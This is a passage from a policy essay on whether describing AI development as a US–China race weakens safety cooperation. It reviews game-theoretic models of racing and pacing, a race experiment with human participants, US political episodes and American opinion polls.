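In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, but real competitors can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

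The firms can either race at full speed forever or practise *pacing*, deliberately limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety slows down, the follower catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety does.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let *λ* measure how dangerous racing is, as the rate at which disasters would arrive if the danger were constant. Starting from a tie with safety up to date, the results are:

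- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

In one of the paper's examples, *g* is one half, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so both racing and pacing are stable when *λ* is between 0.5 and 1. With *λ* at 0.9, one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader gains by slowing down, and development stays safe from then on. If the rival always races, slowing down until the rival catches up earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would be better off if both paced, because neither can bring that about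 alone.

At intermediate danger, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is low, trust cannot make permanent pacing stable in this model, because each firm gains by racing even if the other would have kept to a safe speed. Faster safety research helps because it lowers both thresholds and reduces how much a firm gains by racing ahead of that research.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and danger, only when it deploys a new system after a delay. A firm that secretly races during a delay of length *L* can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices and responds, so at intermediate danger pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. Pacing can survive longer delays when the danger, *λ*, is greater. If *λ* is constant and the other values are as in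 the example, except that the firms start level, the longest delay is about 0.09 when *λ* is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9, measured in the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues' result would support the opposite policy. For governments, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide, because states can observe and respond to each other over several years. But a state that discovers it is just behind might still be tempted to catch up by cutting corners on safety, particularly near the end of a race, when there is little time to respond.

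### What if the other side might never stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper that the same economists published in July, deals more directly with distrust. In its model, two firms develop a technology at full speed until each stops for good. Developing the technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped, while their profits continue.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know that they are rational, neither goes beyond the point where a firm left running alone would prefer to stop. Either firm can safely stop first at that point because it knows the other will then stop too.

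If news of a stop instead takes long enough to arrive, never stopping becomes one of the possible equilibria, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. But the delay may have to be very long. With the paper's illustrative values, it must average more than 15 times the expected wait for a disaster. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly weak explanation for a fatal race, at least when the danger is as severe as in this example.

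Distrust can do more damage. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other will never stop, then in every equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and would have preferred to stop together.

Firms need more trust to stop racing when the technology is less dangerous, because they lose less by racing. With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of twice the expected wait for a disaster, both firms race to ruin if each thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational. If this trust is between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop immediately or race forever. Above 17 per cent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust increases, and at 50 per cent the chance that two rational firms do so is at most about 4 per cent. If the danger is reduced by two-fifths and the other values stay the same, both firms are sure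 to race to ruin whenever trust is below about 38 per cent.

This model comes closest of all these to describing how race framing could cause a race. If American and Chinese officials are each convinced that the other country will never stop, both countries could race even though neither wants to. But if the danger is very great and both governments know it, rhetoric would have to make each government almost certain that the other would never stop in order to cause a race.

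Better monitoring can also make it harder for firms to stop, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going until it has proof. When trust is around 8 per cent in the paper's example, moderately faster news makes it impossible for the firms to stop together, and only much faster news makes it possible again. A government that insists on seeing the other side stop first would be acting the same way.

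### How much does the prize matter, and to whom?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons why companies might develop AI too fast. One is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and the other is the commercial prize for being first. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

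In Gan's model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power they use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the difference in risk. This share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes, and it averages 65 per cent over both orders. If the racing companies instead face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 per cent.

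These shares are weak evidence about real companies. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the speed the scenario assumes, so the strong contest is partly an assumption. Gan also finds that a single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. That conclusion seems more likely to hold in reality, though how much the rivals slow down depends on what the prize is.

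Gan models firms, as do Fudenberg and Koh, while Roussel and colleagues model states. The difference matters because a government can impose a common rule on its own companies, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh say that their results might apply to competition between those two countries. States should find pacing easier to sustain in one respect, because a government has more reason to count the harm to society than the firms in their model, which care only about their own profits. But a state that loses may fear for its independence, so it has more at stake than any company. The models of firms are therefore good evidence about how delay and distrust work, but weaker evidence about how willing states would be to slow down.

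### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

All these models assume rational players. The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a race. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won a prize, and tied players shared it.

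Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. But the more often they chose it, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. For players who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. The researchers originally planned only the two higher levels and added the 10 per cent treatment later.

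The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose it.

The title claims more than the data can support. Its finding comes from analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) in the analysis that accounted for players' first choices, and it was not significant in the one that left them out (*p* = 0.113). When a player had chosen unsafe development in the previous round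 and their opponent had chosen safe, being ahead instead slightly increased the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

The other player's behaviour was a stronger predictor. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had almost twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. This fits the idea that people take risks because others do, but it is still a correlation, because each choice in a pair depends on everything that happened before it.

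The experiment didn't test whether calling something a race makes people less careful. Every pair competed under the same rules, and only the size of the risk varied. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe would hurt both. If people respond mainly to what a rival does, a visible Chinese or American breakthrough may matter more than any speech about one. But governments can't see most of what their rivals do, so they may have to rely on what people say about it.

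### Which inputs could race framing change?

None of these models includes speeches or slogans, so framing could affect their results only by changing one of their inputs.

| Input | Effect in the models | Could race framing change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | The more the laggard dislikes losing, the less safe the leader can be | Yes |
| Prize | A bigger advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive | It could change what governments believe the prize to be |
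| Danger | Greater danger usually favours restraint | It could change the perceived danger, but not the real one |
| Expectations | They decide the outcome when racing and restraint are both stable | Yes, most directly |
| Size of the lead | A big lead lets the leader be safer, but a laggard may still gamble | Not by itself |
| Number of competitors | More competitors usually add to the risk | Not by itself |
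| Delay before rivals see each other's progress | A long delay makes pacing harder | Only if hostility leads to more secrecy |
| Speed of safety research | Faster progress makes pacing easier | Not by itself |

Calling AI development a race could still affect the last four inputs through policy. A government that believes it is in a race may spend more, share less or restrict exports. Those measures would change the lead or the delay, though the government might have adopted them anyway.

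Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that the effect of race framing could depend on how bad states think a catastrophe would be. Suppose the framing raises two equally matched states' estimates of the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1. If they think a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good, each was willing to pause if the other did, but will now race whatever the other does. If they think it would be half as bad, they will race with either estimate, and if they think it would be ten times as bad, they will pause with either estimate.

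If the harm from a disaster is three times the value of a safe win, the states are in a stag hunt whether they put the winner's advantage at 0.7 or at 1, but they need more trust to cooperate at 1. At 0.7, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 23 per cent likely to pause. At 1, that threshold rises to 48 per cent. Race framing might therefore increase the trust that governments need in order to cooperate while reducing the trust they have.

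Talk of a race could also have the opposite effect. People who hear that the prize is enormous may conclude, as Katzke and Futerman do, that losing control of AI would be ruinous. If such talk raised both states' estimates of the harm from a catastrophe by more than it raised their estimates of the value of winning, both would have more reason to pause.

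## How could race framing weaken cooperation?

Each state in these models is a single player, so words can matter only by changing what that player believes. In a real government, officials and lawmakers disagree, and talk of a race can help one side win an argument at home as well as alarm people abroad.

In a 2018 conference paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both the narrative of an AI race and an actual race could encourage corner-cutting on safety and make conflict more likely. Either can exist without the other. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may scrap a useful rule to keep up with a competitor that isn't racing, and two governments can race without saying so. The remedies also differ, because speakers can change their language on their own, while ending a race takes restraint on both sides.

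Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that race language also reflects real changes, such as China's ambitious national goals and the competition between companies for a small pool of talented researchers. It is therefore unclear how much harm the language does by itself.

### Other ways to describe the rivalry

The 2018 paper also looks briefly for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* also calls for a different narrative. It argues that AI will create chances to collaborate as well as strain, and that talk of a zero-sum arms race hides those chances. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of the rhetoric around AI, argues that the arms-race story gives little help in deciding which uses of AI deserve priority.

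The most developed alternative comes from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose *Beyond the AI Race* describes AI as a "shared challenge" that combines competition with interdependence. The two governments would keep competing over capabilities but handle the risks separately from that competition. They could agree on what their terms mean, rehearse how to respond when a system fails, and set up a way to talk about incidents whose cause is unclear.

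This seems a fair description of accidents and terrorism, but a poor one of military AI, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It also matters who proposes it, because an American official who hears about shared challenges from a Chinese state university may suspect an attempt to get the chip controls dropped. Even critics of the race story find the word hard to avoid. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, told an American audience in April 2026 that the US-China race was an "inaccurate narrative" and that "a global race" was under way instead, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

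### Fewer rules at home

Talk of a race could weaken cooperation well before diplomats meet, by helping to defeat domestic rules. A government that has never required its companies to test their models or report accidents will have few results to share with a rival, and will find it hard to keep a promise to do either.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it think every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that the bargain fails to deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation and security they expect from it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Uncertainty about liability can paralyse companies, and clear rules can attract investment.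 Models without safeguards would also help a country's enemies, first with cyberattacks and disinformation and later with biological weapons.

Abiri sets aside whether AI development really is an arms race and argues that deregulation is a bad way to win one. That argument would be just as true if politicians stopped using the phrase. An official could also draw the opposite lesson from the shrinking gap and decide there is no time for rules.

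Fear of China can also be a reason to regulate. In *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), a scholar of international relations argues that China's rapid progress is a leading reason to regulate American companies, because slowing them would slow China too. That is plausible to the extent that Chinese laboratories learn by copying American models.

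Opponents of AI rules have used China as an argument against them, as Andreessen Horowitz did in opposing SB 1047, the Californian bill on safety tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but it is hard to say how much the China argument influenced him.

The race argument sometimes fails badly. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose the arms race without it. The House passed the ban as part of Trump's tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (BusinessWorld, *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, 2025). Trump continued to make the argument, saying that November that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the states' separate rules (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, 2025).

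### The order Trump didn't sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). He gave China as his reason again in September.

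The order would have required very little of companies. They could have chosen to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, as Frazier and Rozenshtein explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The worry about China had some basis, since 90 days is more than a third of an eight-month lead. But the wait would have applied only to public release. A company could have kept developing its next model in the meantime, and one that didn't want to wait could have declined to take part.

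Accounts of Trump's motives differ. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's concern that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Another source, quoted in Frazier and Rozenshtein's article, said Trump "just hates regulation". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the reviews. All these companies faced the same Chinese competitors, so competition with China can't by itself explain why they disagreed.

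The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. If the China argument did change Trump's mind, it delayed the order briefly and may have changed some of the text.

The same reason came up in September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that if Congress regulated in haste "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Trump then posted that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. But over those two days he also said that people were exaggerating the dangers, that the government already had great power over the companies, and that AI needed no guardrail except a smart president. Any one of these beliefs would have been enough for him to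 refuse new rules.

Sam Altman of OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026).

Trump's remarks in November are weaker evidence. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) connects this with his earlier warnings about the race with China, but doesn't quote him giving China as a reason. He may have left that out to be polite while in China, or he may dislike international regulation whoever America's rivals are.

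### What people in China hear

Race framing could also weaken the people in a rival country who want restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its action plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

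This is the most direct evidence for the effect, but it is thin because it rests on one secondhand remark by an unnamed person. Transformer highlights the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance, but the participant may have meant the plan's proposals, such as gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects. A plan with the same proposals and a friendlier first line might have been just as unhelpful.

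Xiao explains that if officials believe one side's gain must be the other's loss, they will read even a precaution as a hostile move, and anyone who proposes cooperation will seem to be giving something away. Xiao considers the danger greatest when a system fails, because a government that already expects hostility may mistake a malfunction for an attack.

Yet talks between experts have continued despite a good deal of race language. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, says that unofficial meetings of Chinese and American specialists, known as Track II dialogues, have gone on quietly for several years and cover loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks. Safeguards still have support inside the Chinese government too. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security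 risks, though a security minister may not have meant the same risks as the person in Shanghai.

Beijing's reply to Amodei that month shows how hard it is to separate words from policies. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called for everyone to work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Neither quoted response addresses the idea of slowing down.

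The *Global Times* objected specifically to the parts of the essay about containing China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. China had already raised the restrictions at talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI and the Chinese wanted the chip restrictions lifted, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех*. The response to the essay would probably have been much the same if it had used more tactful language but proposed the same chip controls.

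### How much should a rival read into it?

Race talk is weaker evidence that a government intends to race if governments willing to show restraint often talk that way too. Suppose China is 60 per cent confident that the United States would show restraint if China did, and that a US government determined to race would talk about a race 95 per cent of the time. If a US government willing to show restraint would talk about a race only 20 per cent of the time, hearing such talk should reduce China's confidence to 24 per cent. If it would talk that way 80 per cent of the time, to please voters or win budgets, China's confidence should fall only to about 56 per cent. In the simplest stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice when confidence is above 50 per cent, China should race in the first case and show restraint in the second.

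The numbers are invented, but American practice looks more like the second case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). If even the chief negotiator talks like this, such talk should tell a well-informed Chinese official little about American intentions. Chip controls are better evidence of those intentions, because they cost American companies sales.

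A speech can do harm even if it doesn't persuade well-informed officials. Someone in Beijing who already opposes safeguards can quote it in a meeting, whether or not anyone there takes it literally. The participant in Shanghai described something closer to this.

### The cost of meeting Chinese scientists

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

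Critics began attacking Sanders before the event. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Fox News wrote that Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" while supporting policies that critics thought would hurt America in the "arms race". The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, suggested that Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres.

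In this case the race language made talking to the other side look like helping it. But the critics also had other grounds. Xue chairs a committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, so they could reasonably point out that he was not simply a private scholar. Sanders is also a democratic socialist who wants to pause the building of data centres, and Fox News would probably have criticised his views on AI even if he had invited nobody from China.

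Sanders went ahead despite the attacks, replying that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The following month, Bessent himself announced that the two "AI superpowers" were going to start talking. Nobody accused Bessent of being taken in, although he and Sanders had both wanted contact with China on overlapping subjects.

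Politicians known for toughness may find it easier to negotiate with China without looking weak. Bessent spent months pressing for tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, and he got them just before he left for talks in Shenzhen in November. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) says this strengthened his position for the talks, although they had yet to produce much. Race language may therefore affect who holds talks more than whether they happen.

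Sanders is a poor test of how many people the attacks deter, because a senator with a national following can ignore them. The people most likely to stay away are government scientists who need security clearances and company researchers whose employers want federal contracts. Their absence would not make the news, so the harm could be larger than the public record suggests.

### Do the words only follow the rivalry?

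The main objection to all three routes is that race language has no effect of its own. Governments compete over AI for money and military strength, and their officials use the word "race" to describe that competition. If they stopped using it, the chip controls and military budgets would remain, and Chinese officials would distrust the United States as much as before.

The history of nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that rivalry alone forces a country to abandon strict safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that American engineers developed the first formal methods of risk analysis for nuclear systems during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recommended that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the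 risk of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies now use a supposed AI arms race to justify dropping such limits for military AI.

The comparison is imperfect because Starr's limit was for nuclear power, where caution did not let the Soviet Union get ahead in bombs. In frontier AI, the model that needs testing is also the one that provides the lead.

A more cynical version of the objection is that China is an excuse. The best evidence comes from one week in December 2025, when David Sacks defended a plan to override state AI laws by saying that those laws would let China "race ahead". That week the US government also moved to let Nvidia sell better chips to China, after the industry had lobbied Congress to drop a clause that would have put American buyers first. A commentator in BusinessWorld concludes that China is treated as a bogeyman except when technology companies want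 to sell to it.

This is some evidence that China was an excuse, but Sacks had long held that America wins when the world, including China, runs on American hardware. On that view, both decisions help America win the race. The state laws are perhaps better evidence. Some of them protect children from harmful chatbots, and it is hard to see how that would help China overtake America. Tegmark made the same complaint at Sanders's event.

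Race framing can change how lawmakers vote even when a company uses it only as an excuse to save money. A company that tells lawmakers it would rather not pay for safety tests will persuade few of them, but it may persuade more by saying that China will win. Lobbyists presumably keep using this argument because they expect it to persuade someone, though the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate is a reason not to assume that it usually works.

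### Can talk of an arms race lead to arms control?

The phrase "arms race" might also help cooperation by reminding people of the Cold War, when the Soviet and American governments set up hotlines and signed treaties as well as building missiles. Xiao uses that history to argue that rivals can manage shared dangers without trusting each other. The two governments agreed to limit their weapons even though they described each other in far more hostile terms than "competitor".

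Calling AI development an "arms race" may harm cooperation less than calling it "a race we must win". An arms race can go on indefinitely at great expense, so both sides have a reason to look for a way out, whereas a race with a finish line gives the leader a reason to keep competing.

Specialists who accept the comparison have not been very hopeful about treaties, though. An article in Defense One (2018) argued that traditional arms control was unlikely to work for this "so-called arms race", because private companies drive AI development and share much of it openly. It also expressed doubt that the 26 states then calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons would get one. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security, also finds traditional arms control badly suited to AGI. But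 taking the race seriously led its contributors to propose other limits, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Bessent has also used the race as a reason for talks. In May 2026 he said that the United States could seek agreements with China because American companies were winning. Race language supported cooperation in this case, but the argument depends on the United States being ahead. If Chinese models caught up, the same reasoning would count against the talks.

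### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The framing does harm of its own | When leaders change their language but not their policies, rivals or lawmakers respond differently |
| The words only follow the rivalry | Race talk increases after new budgets, controls or rival models, and predicts nothing further once we allow for them |
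| China is an excuse | The same people cite China against rules that barely affect frontier AI, and forget it when it would cost them money |
| Arms-race talk makes arms control thinkable | People who use the phrase propose limits more often than people who describe the same rivalry in other terms |

Some of this would be fairly easy to check. Researchers could go through every speech on AI in Congress and test whether members who mention a race are more likely to vote against safety rules than members with similar voting records and donors who don't. They could also check whether members started talking about China before or after they took a position on a bill. If a member opposed a safety rule first and brought up China later, they were probably looking for a way to justify a position they already held.

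The Chinese government's beliefs are harder to study because it doesn't publish its internal debates. Participants in the Track II dialogues could at least report which American actions Chinese colleagues cite when they argue against a safety proposal. If those colleagues nearly always cite chip controls and rarely cite speeches, the case against race framing would be much weaker. Organisers could also record who declines invitations and why, and compare the months after a public attack like the one on Sanders with quieter months.

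## Does race framing change what the public wants?

Researchers can survey the public about race rhetoric, though they can't ask the Chinese leadership what it makes of American speeches. If talk of a race makes voters less willing to deal with a rival, an elected government will lose more support by making any agreement. The most relevant experiment, from 2018, tested a slightly different question.

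### An experiment with three messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. All of them first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China, it said, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing more. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned everyone else to one of three short news articles:

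- a nationalist article, quoting a senior National Security Council official, in favour of heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- a warning that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Everyone then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

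On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The nationalist article and the one quoting Hawking did little to change their answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27 per cent in one place and call it slight in another, so its size is hard to judge. It is also odd that Musk's warning had an effect and Hawking's did not, since both articles warned of catastrophic war. Three articles and two statements made six comparisons, and one of them could have shown an effect by chance.

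Respondents' support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to their support for more military AI. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Even among people who had just read Musk's warning, the correlation was only −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, which gives the study's detailed results.

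Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing messages that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. Such messages might well change some answers, but people can consistently want both military investment and cooperation if they think China will negotiate seriously only with a strong opponent.

### The missing group

Every group read that an arms race was beginning, and both policy statements contained the phrase "AI arms race", so the study did not test race framing against its absence. If those words made everyone more hostile to China, or more eager to cooperate, comparing the four groups could not have revealed it, because the change would have been the same in each. The study does show that urging people to stay ahead had little effect once they had heard there was a race.

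A fifth group, given the same facts and questions with no mention of an arms race, would have allowed that test. Recent polls don't include that comparison either, and the laboratory experiment in which pairs of players raced each other used the same description throughout.

An undated poll by America's New Majority Project tests this somewhat more directly. The group, which publishes its results with advice on how to use them in political arguments, asked Americans about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for policies that allow rapid development rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent.

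That is a large change, and the one opponents of AI rules would hope for when they mention China. But the published results include no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster wanted. The poll also did more than change the wording, since it raised the specific danger of a Chinese lead. Even after hearing about that danger, more people wanted limits than rapid development.

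In an informal pilot with 42 volunteers from an online community, those who first imagined a military crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough gave slightly higher odds of later cooperation between the two countries. With so few participants, the result is only a reason to run a larger study.

### Why people can want both leadership and strict rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though how strongly they seem to want it depends on the scale they are given. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). It was extremely or very important to 43 per cent, somewhat important to 34 per cent, and not too or not at all important to 22 per cent. Among Republicans, 54 per cent chose one of the top two answers, compared with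 34 per cent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

A RAND survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 asked almost the same question on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventy-two per cent gave a score of at least 6, including 37 per cent who gave a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win. That overstates the result, because a person can want America to be first without thinking that second place would be a disaster. Pew's results suggest a similar but milder opinion, since 77 per cent thought leadership at least somewhat important but fewer than half thought it very important.

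Respondents to RAND's survey also wanted oversight. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 per cent rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems for safety at 6 or more out of 10. Nearly half rated it 10, a larger share than gave that rating to American leadership.

Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. It also found that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 per cent must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100), and the share could be as high as 79 per cent.

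Wanting America to lead in AI conflicts with wanting safety rules only if the rules would make America lose its lead. If American companies were eight months ahead and safety tests delayed them by one month, they would still be ahead. People may also expect other countries to adopt similar rules, or think that a country isn't really leading if nobody trusts its AI. Pollsters usually ask about leadership and safety separately, so respondents don't have to decide how much of one they would give up for the other.

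People also distinguish between kinds of dealings with China, and can consistently support limits on AI weapons while opposing chip sales. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) cites two American polls from autumn 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In one, 59 per cent supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20 per cent did not. In the other, 71 per cent disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

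### How wording produces either headline

When pollsters do make people choose, they get very different answers. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research on 3–7 April 2026. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, report a poll of American adults by the consultancy Public First, published in May 2024. The options differed more than the headlines would suggest:

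| Source | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if America potentially gives up its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Dupont and colleagues | Develop AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems, or develop it responsibly even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | 43% for the frontier, 35% for responsibility |

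The only drawback of rules that Gallup's question mentioned was slower development, which many people who distrust AI would count as a benefit. Change Research mentioned China only as a possible new leader. Public First presented losing the lead as something America would allow, and gave no drawback for the other option. Fewer people would probably have chosen that option if it had read "stay at the frontier, even if this means more serious accidents".

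Campaigners on either side could therefore commission an honest poll and get a headline that supports their position. But wording may not explain the whole difference between the Public First and Change Research polls. They were conducted two years apart, and one surveyed registered voters while the other surveyed all adults. Roughly a fifth of Public First's respondents didn't choose either option, so even a small change in the question could have changed which option led.

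In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. A majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Politicians could therefore accurately cite this survey to say that voters want to beat China or that they want regulation.

### Rules with whom?

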